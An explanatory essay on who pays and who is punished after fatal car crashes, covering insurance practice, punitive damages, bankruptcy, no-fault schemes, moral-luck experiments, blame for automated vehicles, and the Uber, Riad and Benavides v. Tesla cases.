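Families could sometimes get more by pursuing the driver's own savings or house. Baker interviewed 39 injury lawyers in Connecticut in 1999. Some called this "blood money", and nearly all said they avoided pursuing it after an ordinary accident. A defence lawyer described an unwritten rule that "you take the coverage and you go home". None of the lawyers had heard of anyone losing a home to pay such a claim.

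The lawyers' reasons were partly moral. They said that insurers exist to pay claims, whereas taking a family's house because somebody made a mistake would ruin a second family. They said most clients felt the same way.

There were also good practical reasons. One lawyer had a client with a claim against a music teacher who earned $45,000 a year and had three children, an old car and no equity in his house. The client could take the $100,000 from the teacher's insurance policy now, or she could go to trial, win a larger judgment, and get the same $100,000 four years later after the teacher went bankrupt.

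Baker was not entirely convinced. He noted that many drivers do have something worth taking, and that the credit industry makes money from people with less. The lawyers said nobody would hand over personal savings without a trial, yet most of the personal payments they described came from settlements before a verdict. Lawyers who work for a percentage also benefit from settling quickly for the insurance money. Baker thought it was impossible to tell from the interviews whether their clients lost out.

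Three claimants' lawyers rejected the rule altogether. They thought a lawyer's duty was to the client, and one asked why drivers should be able to protect themselves by not buying insurance.

The others made exceptions of their own. Several thought it fair to pursue wealthy people who had bought too little insurance. In one case, a driver with a $100,000 policy left a boy in a coma. The boy's parents discovered that the driver owned about 12 properties, and the driver paid a significant sum himself.

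Drunk driving was the exception the lawyers had met most often. One said he had far fewer qualms about pursuing a drunk driver than one who had been on a mobile phone. Criminal courts make much the same distinction. Lawyers also sometimes pursued a driver who had caused a death without being seriously at fault. One lawyer's firm had asked a driver for up to about $25,000 on top of a $300,000 insurance payment. The $25,000 was the only part of the settlement that punished anyone. It did little to compensate the family, who wanted the driver to feel it.

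But families who want this do not always get it. Defence lawyers said that claimants' own lawyers usually tried to talk them into accepting the insurance money, even in bad drunk-driving cases.

Baker concluded that drivers' own money makes up a very small fraction of settlements, but his interviews cannot show how small. He did not choose the lawyers at random, they all worked in one state, and they may have described themselves as kinder than they were. However, he looked for lawyers who broke the rule and found few. The 30 lawyers he had interviewed in Florida in 1996 also gave similar accounts of how insurance shapes a case. According to a review of Baker's later work, published on the legal site Jotwell, lawyers who work for a percentage are reluctant to sue uninsured people at all.

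### Punitive damages against drunk drivers

Judges and jurors can single out drunk drivers more directly by awarding punitive damages. In *Taylor v. Superior Court*, a 1979 decision that California's judges later quoted in Watson's murder case, the state's supreme court allowed an injured man to seek punitive damages from an allegedly drunk driver. Ordinary negligence, such as merely glancing away from the road, is not enough for such a claim.

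California and New York do not allow drivers to insure themselves against punitive damages, because the damages do little to punish a driver whose insurer pays them. Some other states allow such insurance. English courts award punitive damages only in narrow categories of case, which do not include ordinary drunk driving. An English insurer must normally pay a drunk driver's victim in full, but it may be able to recover the money from the driver.

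The American ban on insuring punitive damages means that a family collects nothing from such an award if the driver has no money. Lawyers in both states told Baker that claimants mostly used punitive damages as a bargaining threat, which they dropped in return for a larger compensatory payment that the insurer could cover.

Something similar happens when a driver hits someone on purpose. Liability policies usually exclude intentional harm, and the victim needs the insurer's money, so the victim's lawyer has a reason to describe the crash as negligence. The driver who most deserves to pay personally may then avoid paying.

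### Debts that survive bankruptcy

Suppose the family in the $2 million example sues anyway and wins. After the insurer pays its $50,000, the driver still owes $1.95 million. A driver who was careless but sober can usually have that debt cancelled in bankruptcy, but the U.S. Code (2005) excludes debts "for death or personal injury" caused by illegally operating a motor vehicle, boat or aircraft while intoxicated.

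Without this rule, most drunk drivers could probably escape the debt, because the general exclusion covers only "willful and malicious" injury. The US Supreme Court read those words narrowly in *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998), a case about an uninsured doctor's malpractice, and said they cover neither negligence nor recklessness. One of its reasons was that Congress would not have needed a separate rule for drunk drivers if the general exclusion already covered negligence (quoted on appeal in *Gene Koury Auto v. Westmoreland*). A sober driver who kills somebody while racing or texting may be able to cancel a debt that a drunk driver would still owe.

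In the *Criminal Victims Protection Act of 1990*, Congress rewrote the rule that stops drunk drivers from using bankruptcy to cancel certain debts. The rule does not cover property damage, and the judge in *Metro Government of Nashville v. Williams (In Re Williams)* could find no reported decision that had extended it that far. A bankrupt drunk driver who cannot cancel the debt for a victim's death may therefore be able to cancel the debt for the victim's car.

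The rule hurts the driver more than it helps the family. In New York, creditors can generally take up to 10% of a debtor's gross pay. A driver earning $50,000 a year would pay at most $5,000 a year, and at that rate would need 390 years to pay off $1.95 million, even without interest. The driver could be making payments for decades, and the family would still never receive most of the money.

### No-fault insurance and New Zealand's public scheme

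All of these claims depend on proving that somebody was to blame. Under no-fault insurance, people injured in a crash can claim medical costs and lost wages from an insurer, usually their own or that of the car involved, no matter who caused the crash. In return, they give up some of their right to sue. Saskatchewan in Canada introduced such a system in 1946. Massachusetts was the first American state to do so, in 1971, and 16 states had one by 1975. About a dozen still have one, including New York.

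No American state has completely abolished lawsuits over crashes. States that limit them still let injured people sue if their medical bills or injuries pass a threshold. In New York, a death meets that threshold. The family in the crosswalk case could therefore bring its claim.

The thresholds matter more for minor injuries. *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents* (Hammitt and Rolph, 1985) found that even modest thresholds halved the number of successful claimants, and that the strictest might exclude nine-tenths of potential claimants. It found little sign that people inflated their medical bills to get over the threshold.

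No-fault insurance raised costs because medical claims grew so much, although supporters had expected it to save money by keeping lawyers out. Injury costs in no-fault states were 12% higher than in fault-based states in 1987 and 73% higher by 2004, according to a RAND study reported by Insurance Journal (2010). *How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* (2015) found that households spent 12% less on car insurance after their state repealed no-fault.

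New Zealand went much further in 1974. A public body, now called the Accident Compensation Corporation, pays for treatment and part of the lost income after almost any accidental injury, on or off the road. The money comes from levies on employers, workers, vehicle owners and petrol, and from general taxation. In exchange, injured people and bereaved families cannot sue for compensation.

If a New Zealander who earned NZ$100,000 a year dies in a crash, the scheme bases its payments on 80% of those earnings, or NZ$80,000. A surviving partner receives 60% of that amount, or NZ$48,000 a year, usually for at least five years. Each dependent child receives 20%, or NZ$16,000 a year. The payments are the same whether or not the driver was drunk or otherwise at fault, could afford to pay, or was ever found.

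In New Zealand, prosecutors can still charge a driver with careless driving causing death, and judges can order a convicted driver to pay the family for emotional harm. Families can sue for exemplary damages only if the driver consciously took the risk, so a driver who was merely careless faces no civil claim for the death.

### Whether insurance makes drivers less careful

Drivers who know an insurer will pay for their mistakes have less reason to avoid them, a problem economists call moral hazard. They still have other reasons to be careful, including their own safety, their licence and their premiums. In the survey OPB reported, more than a third of drivers said they avoided filing claims to keep their premiums low. So drivers do respond to premiums, but not claiming for a dented bumper is much easier than never being distracted.

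Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, tested whether insurance increases road deaths. They looked at what happened between 1970 and 1998 when American states made insurance compulsory, which led some people to buy a policy for reasons unrelated to how they drove. Comparing insured and uninsured drivers directly would have been misleading, because the two groups differ in many other ways. They estimated that road deaths rose by 2% for each percentage point fall in the share of drivers who were uninsured.

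Cohen and Dehejia also estimated that no-fault laws increased traffic deaths by about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 a year if applied to the whole country. Most states had introduced no-fault and compulsory insurance together, so earlier studies had mixed up the two effects. Cohen and Dehejia separated them by comparing no-fault states with states that had made insurance compulsory but kept fault-based claims.

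Several other studies found similar results. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, by Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, found higher rates of fatal accidents under no-fault between 1982 and 1994. Cohen and Dehejia also cite research that found more deaths under no-fault in Quebec and in Australia and New Zealand. *On the Road Again* found that death rates were higher after states raised their minimum insurance limits. If the higher limits were the cause, California's recent increase will compensate more victims but may also lead to a few more deaths.

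But the evidence is far from settled. Cohen and Dehejia reviewed four earlier American studies besides the one by Cummins, Phillips and Weiss. One found that no-fault increased deaths, another reran the same analysis with more years of data and found the opposite, and two found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia's own no-fault result was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at the four years around each change in the law. Their measure of uninsured drivers was not very precise, because it came from insurance claims and also counted hit-and-runs.

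The 2% estimate also looks too large to apply today. The share of uninsured drivers rose by 2.8 percentage points between 2017 and 2023. At that rate, deaths should have fallen by 5% to 6%, but they rose by about 9%. The pandemic and other changes could have hidden an effect, but there is no sign of one in the totals.

Even if insurance does cause some deaths, abolishing it would be a poor remedy. Most drivers could not pay compensation for a death themselves, so more families would receive nothing. Cohen and Dehejia stressed that their results were only one part of the case for or against compulsory insurance.

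The no-fault result is also puzzling because most drivers in fault-based states were insured, so they would have paid little of a victim's claim under either system. If no-fault laws did make them less careful, the prospect of higher premiums and an unpleasant lawsuit must have been enough to influence how they drove.

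## How people judge unintended deaths caused by drivers and machines

A bad driver's insurance premiums, civil damages and prison sentence depend heavily on whether the driving hurt anybody, which is often a matter of luck. Philosophers disagree about whether that is fair. Psychologists have tested how much ordinary people's judgments depend on the harm and how much on the driver's state of mind, and whether those judgments change when a machine was driving.

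### Two drunk drivers and one pedestrian

Two equally drunk drivers can face very different punishments if only one of them happens to kill someone. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two such drivers in Massachusetts, one of whom hits a tree and the other a girl playing in the snow. The first could expect a $250 fine, while the second, who killed the girl, faced between two and a half and 15 years in prison.

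The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave this puzzle its best-known formulation in the 1970s, also using a drunk driver as an example. Most people accept that nobody is to blame for things beyond their control, yet they judge each other for actions whose results depend partly on chance. Nagel called this moral luck. Both drivers controlled the same things, so they ought to be equally to blame, but few people would be happy to see them receive the same sentence. Nagel did not think the puzzle had a simple solution.

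The case for punishing two drivers alike when only one hits a pedestrian is that they made the same decision and knew the same things, so it is hard to see how one could deserve ten years in prison and the other a fine. Deterrence also supports punishing them alike, because the threat of prison can influence drivers only before they crash, when neither knows whether a pedestrian will be in the way.

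It is hard to choose one sentence for all drivers who take the same risk, whether or not they kill someone. By Steven Levitt's rough figures, driving drunk for ten miles carries about a one in 500,000 risk of a fatal crash. Suppose a driver who kills someone would normally serve ten years. If the state divided those ten years equally among all 500,000 drivers who took the same risk, each would serve about ten minutes. That would be an insult to the family of a pedestrian whom one of them killed, but it would be monstrous to give every driver ten years.

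Another reason to let the outcome count is that the family will judge from the sentence how seriously the state takes the death, and a $250 fine suggests that it hardly matters. The American philosopher David Lewis suggested another defence in a paper about attempted murder, where he described the law as running a kind of lottery. Two equally guilty drivers, only one of whom kills someone, take the same risk of a long sentence, so in a sense they receive the same punishment. This is ingenious, but a judge who openly rolled dice to decide which of them went to prison would soon be removed, and it isn't obvious that letting a pedestrian's movements decide is any fairer.

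Courts also never know that two drivers were identical. A death is some evidence that the driving was bad, and it gives the police a reason to investigate. Under English law, the maximum sentence for dangerous driving depends heavily on the outcome.

### How far outcomes change people's judgments

Cushman tested whether people use the same information to judge whether an act was wrong and to decide how much to punish it. Over three experiments, 1,120 volunteers on a website read short stories in which somebody might hurt another person. In one story, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differed in whether she expected the heat to burn her partner's hand, whether she wanted it to, and whether it did. Each volunteer answered only one kind of question, on a scale from one to seven.

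The table shows how much of the variation in the average answers each factor explained in the first two experiments.

| Question | Expecting the harm | Wanting the harm | Whether the harm happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The harm hardly affected whether people thought Jenny had acted wrongly, but it considerably affected blame and punishment. Even so, her state of mind affected the answers to all four questions much more than the harm did.

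Cushman concluded that people make these judgments by examining what the person was thinking and, separately, by starting from the harm and looking for whoever caused it. An odd result from the third experiment supports this. In some versions of the story, the partner let go of Jenny's metal in time but then picked up another hot piece and got burned. People blamed Jenny less in these versions than when nobody got hurt, presumably because the injury made them look for whoever caused it, and Jenny hadn't.

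In their review *Mental states*, Kupfer and colleagues (2026) accept the broad pattern but point out that people also reason backwards from an outcome to what the person must have been thinking. If so, a death can make a driver seem more reckless as well as more deserving of punishment.

None of Cushman's stories was about driving, and a person who wants to burn somebody is very different from a driver who glances away from the road. This weakness is common. Nobes and colleagues (2023) observe that most researchers vary intention and outcome but few vary negligence, which is the issue in most road deaths.

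Kneer and Machery (2019) studied carelessness in *No luck for moral luck*. In their story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a filling bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version, the mother, Anna, comes back to find her son drowned. In the other, the mother, Beth, finds her son still standing there. One group of 196 Americans read about only one of the mothers, and another group of 95 read about both.

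The middle columns of the table give the size of the outcome's effect. An effect of 0.5 means the child's death raised the average rating by half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary.

| Judgment | Effect when people read about one mother | Effect when people read about both | Share who rated the two mothers identically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
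| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

When people could compare the mothers, most blamed Anna and Beth equally, but they were much more divided about punishment. When Kneer and Machery asked 89 other people directly, 87% agreed that the mothers were equally to blame, but 52% agreed that they deserved the same punishment. A second story, about a toymaker who uses paint without testing it for lead, gave similar results. Of 320 people who read both versions, 83% blamed the lucky and unlucky toymakers equally, and 55% gave them the same punishment.

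Kneer and Machery concluded that the philosophical puzzle does not arise, because most people who think about it don't believe that luck affects blame. That seems fair for blame, but it doesn't resolve the legal version of the puzzle. A third to a half of participants still wanted to punish the unlucky person more, even though they mostly considered that person's conduct no worse.

They also found why the outcome matters so much to people who hear only one version. Among 566 participants, those who learned that the child had drowned put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, while those who learned that he was fine put it at 47%. The first group was also more likely to say that the mother should have realised the danger, but the two groups did not differ on whether she had realised it.

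Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that something was likely because it happened. It is a serious problem for an offence such as criminally negligent homicide, where jurors must decide whether the driver should have noticed the risk. Jurors never see the drivers who drove the same way and got home safely. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* tested three ways of reducing the bias and reported that some looked promising.

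### Motives, news reports and other influences

Jurors also have to decide what caused a crash, and *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) showed that this is not a purely factual question. In the study, 174 American students read about John, who was driving at about 40 miles per hour in a 30 mph zone when he hit another car and broke the other driver's collarbone and arm. Half of them read that John was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and the other half read that he was hurrying home to hide a vial of cocaine.

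In every version, something else also contributed to the crash: oil on the road, a branch covering the stop sign, or another driver who ignored a stop sign. Alicke asked the students to name the primary cause.

| Other contributing cause | Named John when he was hiding a present | Named John when he was hiding cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| Oil on the road | 19 of 29 | 28 of 29 |
| Branch over the stop sign | 16 of 29 | 24 of 29 |
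| Other driver ran the stop sign | 8 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Total | 43 of 87 (49%) | 69 of 87 (79%) |

John drove at the same speed in both stories, and the cocaine in his bedroom could not have affected how quickly his car stopped. The students seem to have picked the cause they most disapproved of. When they rated John's causal role from 0 to 10 instead, the difference was much smaller (6.5 with the cocaine and 5.7 with the present), so the experiment may partly show which cause people choose when they can name only one.

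Jurors in a drunk-driving case may reason in the same way. If they are angry that the driver had been drinking, they may too readily accept that the drinking caused the crash, even if the pedestrian stepped out too late for any driver to stop. An automated driving system has no motives of its own, so jurors who want to find a bad one will have to look for it in the people who built the system, sold it or were supposed to be watching it.

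Few experiments use real driving offences, but *Assigning Punishment*, an American Bar Foundation study, showed people realistic news stories about vehicular homicide in Minnesota. Readers who learned very little about the driver tended to choose a middling punishment. Readers were harsher when the story described morally charged conduct. When the story mentioned the driver's immigration status, some readers stayed neutral and others were harsher, largely according to their politics.

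The answers near the middle of the scale suggest that a death alone does not make people demand the harshest penalty. Some of them may only reflect uncertainty, though, since people tend to choose the middle of a scale when they have little information. The effect of immigration status is more worrying because it has no bearing on how badly somebody drove. The same is true of the victim's sex in the American sentencing records that Glaeser and Sacerdote studied.

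Petitions are a poor substitute for this sort of research. The people who signed the British petition on hit-and-runs already wanted longer sentences.

### When a machine shares the driving

In many cars, a person and a machine already share the driving. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018; later version published in 2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues studied how people divide the blame when such a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the stories they gave people had a main driver and a second driver who could take over, and either could be a person or a machine. A machine that steers while a person supervises is driver assistance, and a person who steers with a machine ready to intervene is closer to emergency braking. For comparison, some stories had a single driver, either a person in an ordinary car or a machine in a fully automated one.

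In some two-driver cases, the main driver is about to miss the pedestrian, but the second driver wrongly swerves into them. People mostly blamed the second driver for these crashes, with no significant difference between a person (an average score of 53) and a machine (50). In the other cases, the main driver heads straight for the pedestrian and the second driver fails to intervene, so both are at fault. For these crashes, the 786 participants in the first study blamed the person about 17 points more than the machine.

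People judged the machine less harshly only when it shared the driving with a person. As the main driver, its combined score for blame and causal responsibility was 68 when another machine was supervising and 57 when a person was. In the second study, a fully automated car scored 76, compared with 60 for a car that a person was supervising. These scores also combine ratings of the car and its manufacturer, so they can't show whether people blamed the company more than the software.

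Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with the makers of driver assistance, and suggested that national safety rules might work better than lawsuits. The Florida jury that awarded punitive damages against Tesla was not lenient, but that is only one verdict. In a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, people did not blame the human driver significantly more than the machine, so the pattern is not universal.

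The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator absorbs the blame for a system he or she barely controls, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service staff, reviews later research suggesting that blame shifts away from the operator as automation increases. Zhai and colleagues found that people held humans less responsible in more automated vehicles, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. Li and colleagues found that people gave manufacturers and governments more responsibility when an automated vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did.

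People still gave some responsibility to the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expected occupants to foresee that the car might hurt somebody. Awad and colleagues had noticed the same thing and thought passengers might seem to accept some responsibility just by getting in. This is hard to defend, because a taxi passenger has about as much control over the driver as these occupants have over the car, and nobody blames taxi passengers for a crash.

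*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) asked mock jurors to divide the fault for accidental harm involving a generative AI system. Their rankings of the parties' fault could be reliably predicted from their views on who caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it and who could have prevented it. The cases were civil and did not involve cars, but the same questions would be awkward for someone supervising a driver-assistance system, who has a clear duty to intervene but may have only a second or two to do so.

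### Whether people want to punish the machine itself

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about harm caused by a computer program, a robot or a person. Each participant read about one case, set in medicine or war, and rated from 0 to 3 how responsible the offender was, how aware it was of its actions and how much punishment it deserved.

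| | Person | AI program or robot |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 2.34 | 1.48 |
| Deserved punishment | 2.41 | 1.42 |
| Awareness | 1.92 | 0.54 |

People wanted to punish the machines less than humans, but still quite a lot given that they thought the machines were barely aware of what they were doing. They did not expect punishment to deter the machines (−0.75 on a scale from −2 to +2) or to achieve retribution (−0.89). They also opposed letting machines own property, which a machine would need to pay a fine.

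These answers are less contradictory if "punishing" a robot just means fixing it. Participants tended to think that machines could learn from their mistakes (+0.55), but those who thought so did not want to punish them any more than the others did (correlation −0.02). Lima and colleagues repeated the study with a smaller sample of 244 people who matched the American population and got similar results.

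Participants were more divided than the averages suggest, because a significant number wanted no punishment for the machine at all. The survey also asked how much the machine should be punished, so someone who would never have thought of punishing software may still have picked "a little" when given the option. When Lima and colleagues asked about manufacturers, users and others connected with the machine, participants held all of them responsible too and wanted to punish them to a similar degree.

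### The retribution gap

The legal scholar John Danaher predicted this conflict several years earlier in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). He argues that most people are retributivists by instinct, meaning they believe wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it. When a robot causes serious harm, they will therefore look for someone to punish, even if nobody deserves it. The robot lacks the kind of mind that can be guilty. Its makers often won't deserve punishment either, because they did not intend the harm and may not have been able to foresee it.

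Danaher considers it much easier to decide who pays than whom to punish. Legislators can make companies pay without proof of fault, or compensate victims from a public fund, much as New Zealand does. But money does not satisfy people who want punishment. After the 2008 financial crisis, he notes, the public wanted individual bankers punished and was not content with fines for their banks.

He gives two reasons why the makers may escape blame. A system that learns can behave in ways its programmers never expected, and the team that built it may be so large that each member's share of the blame is tiny. He does not claim that the makers always escape blame. A manager who hid a known braking fault would be easy to blame, so there would be no gap. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* restates the argument and also limits it to "certain situations" in which no human can justly be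 held responsible.

Danaher's psychological evidence for a retribution gap is weaker than it looks. In the experiments he cites, by Carlsmith and Darley, people matched punishment to how blameworthy the offender was. People that sensitive to blame might accept that nobody should be punished when nobody is to blame. Cushman's experiments, in which the harm itself increased punishment, and the answers that Lima and colleagues collected are better evidence for a gap.

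Danaher anticipated that people might take out their anger on the machine, as Basil Fawlty does in the sitcom Fawlty Towers when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. He thought this would only trick people into feeling that justice had been done, and would give companies a reason to design robots that attract blame so that people don't look for anyone else to blame.

A more practical reply is to make senior managers answer for whatever their company releases, as military commanders can answer for their troops. Managers who knew this in advance would have a strong reason to be careful. Danaher mainly worries that they might go to prison for things they knew nothing about. He mentions the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the Americans executed for his troops' war crimes although he had reportedly lost contact with them. He also thinks such a rule could delay machines that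 would save lives.

Other critics deny that there is a responsibility gap. According to Lima and colleagues, Deborah Johnson argues that designers can take responsibility for what they build, so gaps arise only if designers choose to allow them, and Henrik Sætra argues that people who deploy a system they don't understand are responsible for that decision. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* adds Christian List's view that some AI systems might themselves be responsible, as organisations can be.

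Sætra's point is strong against a company that releases a badly tested car. It is weaker when a company has tested its cars thoroughly and found that they crash far less than human drivers, and one of them still kills someone. The company could foresee some deaths, but so can every manufacturer of ordinary cars.

Some of these writers are also addressing different questions. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* distinguishes whether a machine can deserve punishment from who must explain and justify what happened. A company can fully explain a death to the victim's family even if nobody deserves prison.

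In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) accepts that people will want retribution but argues that they should resist the feeling. He argues that anger evolved because punishing people had useful effects, such as making them cooperate, so the feeling that someone must suffer is poor evidence that suffering has any value apart from those effects. He compares the feeling to an unconscious prejudice, which people can't help having but can try not to act on.

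If this argument works, it undermines retribution against drunk drivers just as much as against robots. But even a retributivist who rejects it believes that punishing an innocent programmer is wrong, and so should agree with Kraaijeveld about the cases that matter here. Legislators who would rather punish to deter still face a limit. *'Hard AI Crime'* explains that, for many theorists, a sentence must not exceed what the offender deserves, however useful a harsher one might be.

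Danaher thought an unfilled gap could lead people to blame scapegoats or lose faith in the law, but it might also give an opening to people who oppose retributive punishment altogether. There are a few signs of anger. Kraaijeveld mentions reports that people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation for the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car had killed in Arizona in 2018. These reports involve only a handful of vans in one area.

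Ordinary road deaths are probably a better test. Danaher says mere negligence is not enough for retributive blame. By that definition, sober drivers who glance away and kill pedestrians have left retribution gaps for as long as there have been cars. Many bereaved families object, but most people have tolerated these gaps. They might be less forgiving of a company than of a driver whose mistake they could imagine making, but they are used to accepting deaths for which nobody goes to prison.

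### From survey answers to charges and verdicts

Survey participants can say a driver deserves punishment without sending anyone to prison, and unlike prosecutors, they don't have to name an offence or prove it. Long Island's prosecutors almost never charged sober drivers who stayed at the scene, though local people might have said those drivers deserved punishment.

Survey participants usually read a few sentences and answer alone, while jurors hear evidence for days, receive instructions on the law and have to persuade each other. This could correct some of the biases in the experiments. It could also make others worse, because jurors see the victim's family and photographs of the crash. They also still see only the unlucky driver, not others who drove the same way and harmed no one.

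In real cases, the public is not consistently more punitive than the legal system. Jurors have a reputation for sympathising with careless drivers, yet in New York juries convicted Cabrera and Boutin, and judges overturned the convictions. Because prosecutors try to predict what a jury will do, public attitudes can affect whom they charge even if no juror ever expresses them.

The same caution applies to machines. In the Uber and Tesla cases, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel, as one would expect from the experiments on shared control. But they also had a simpler reason to do so, since the law already treated that person as the driver.

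## What followed deaths and injuries involving automated driving

In the two best-known American prosecutions over deaths involving partly automated cars, the defendant was the person in the driver's seat. Companies have faced lawsuits, fines and lost permits. Federal prosecutors charged one company, Cruise, with a crime, but the charge concerned a false report to a regulator about a crash, not the crash itself.

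The kind of technology matters a good deal. Tesla's Autopilot, as sold in 2019, was driver assistance, so the person using it had to watch the road and was still legally the driver. Cruise and Waymo ran robotaxis, which are taxis with an automated driving system and nobody in the driver's seat. Uber's test car in Arizona fell in between, because Uber was still developing its automated driving system and paid a person to supervise it.

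### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian's Self-Driving Car Death* (Meyer, 2019) reports that, according to police, Vasquez had been watching a television talent show on her phone and looked up half a second before the collision.

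Federal investigators found that the car's automated braking was switched off at the time, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Uber relied on the safety driver to brake instead, so Vasquez was the main protection against a mistake by the system. She was not looking at the road.

Sheila Polk, a prosecutor from another Arizona county, reviewed the case for the county where Herzberg died. In March 2019 she announced there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but asked the police to investigate Vasquez further. She wanted an expert to determine from the video what someone in the driver's seat would or should have seen, given the car's speed and the lighting. Vasquez had told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere" on a dimly lit street, according to the Phoenix television station ABC15.

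Prosecutors charged Vasquez in 2020 with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of a year in prison. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The plea agreement allowed the conviction to become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona.

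The wrong party may seem to have been punished, because Uber chose to disable the braking and gave one person the tedious job of watching a system that usually needed no help. People in that position tend to stop paying attention, a problem known as automation complacency. *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, a 2023 JURIST commentary by law professor William Widen and engineer Philip Koopman, criticised prosecutors for ignoring this problem as a possible excuse.

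Complacency is a better excuse for a wandering mind than for watching a television show. Vasquez was being paid to watch the road, and she had much longer to reconsider than a driver who glances away for a second. But complacency also counts against Uber, because a company that relies on human attention should expect that attention to lapse. A civil court could decide, under ordinary negligence, whether one safety driver was an adequate precaution. Convicting Uber of negligent homicide would have required proof of a gross departure from reasonable care, and the company could have answered that it had put a person in the car to deal with the system's mistakes.

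### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was behind the wheel of a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The car left a freeway, ran a red light in the Los Angeles suburb of Gardena at 74 miles per hour and hit a Honda Civic. Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez, who were in the Honda, died at the scene. A Tesla engineer later testified that nobody had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

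NHTSA sent investigators and confirmed that Autopilot had been in use. In October 2021, Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad, a limousine service driver, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio reported in *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash involving Autopilot* (2022) that he appeared to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash in which the driver was using a widely sold driver-assistance system. The charging documents did not mention Autopilot.

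Riad pleaded no contest to both counts, each of which alleged gross negligence. He faced more than seven years in prison, but in June 2023 the judge gave him probation (Fortune, 2023). Autobody News' *Tesla Driver in Fatal Model S Crash in CA Gets Probation* puts the term at two years. The sentence also included 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service and 100 hours of community service. That December the court ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution, which is compensation for the victims' losses.

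Both families also sued Riad and Tesla. They accused Riad of negligence and Tesla of selling cars that could accelerate suddenly and lacked effective automatic emergency braking. One family said Riad had a record of traffic violations and could not handle such a powerful car.

Autopilot gave Riad no defence to the charge. NHTSA said that every car then on sale needed a human driver "to be in control at all times", and that every state's law held that driver responsible. A driver who went through a red light at 74 miles per hour without Autopilot would probably have faced the same charge.

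Widen and Koopman suggest that automation complacency could have been one reason why neither Riad nor Vasquez went to jail. This is plausible, but two cases cannot establish it. Both defendants also gave up their right to a trial, and California judges sometimes give probation to drivers who kill someone while driving without automation. Ramon Pacheco, the truck driver who killed a motorcyclist while making a U-turn, also received probation, though for a less serious form of manslaughter.

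Drivers were not usually prosecuted, as Riad was, over deaths linked to Tesla's driver assistance. The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) reports that by August 2023 federal regulators were looking into at least 35 crashes and 17 deaths since 2016. Some of the dead were the Tesla drivers themselves, so not every death could have led to a driver's prosecution. Experts read the charges against Riad as a warning to other drivers that they could not leave the driving to Autopilot.

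Regulators could also act on the cars. In December 2023, after a two-year federal investigation, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to update the software meant to check whether drivers were paying attention. A recall can reach every driver who might make Riad's mistake, including those who have never heard of his case, without punishing anyone.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Tesla itself suffered a much heavier loss in a civil case. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at 65 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured. The system had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla,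 Inc.*

A representative of Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla in 2021, according to a pre-trial opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. In 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. The award against Tesla totaled about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

| Part of the verdict | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| All compensatory damages | $130 million |
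| Tesla's 33% share of those damages | $43 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla to pay | $243 million |

The first figure in the table is Tesla's $43 million share divided by 33%. By the same arithmetic, McGee's 67% share would be about $87 million, which hardly any driver could pay. The jury assigned McGee twice as much blame as Tesla, yet it ordered Tesla to pay more than the total losses.

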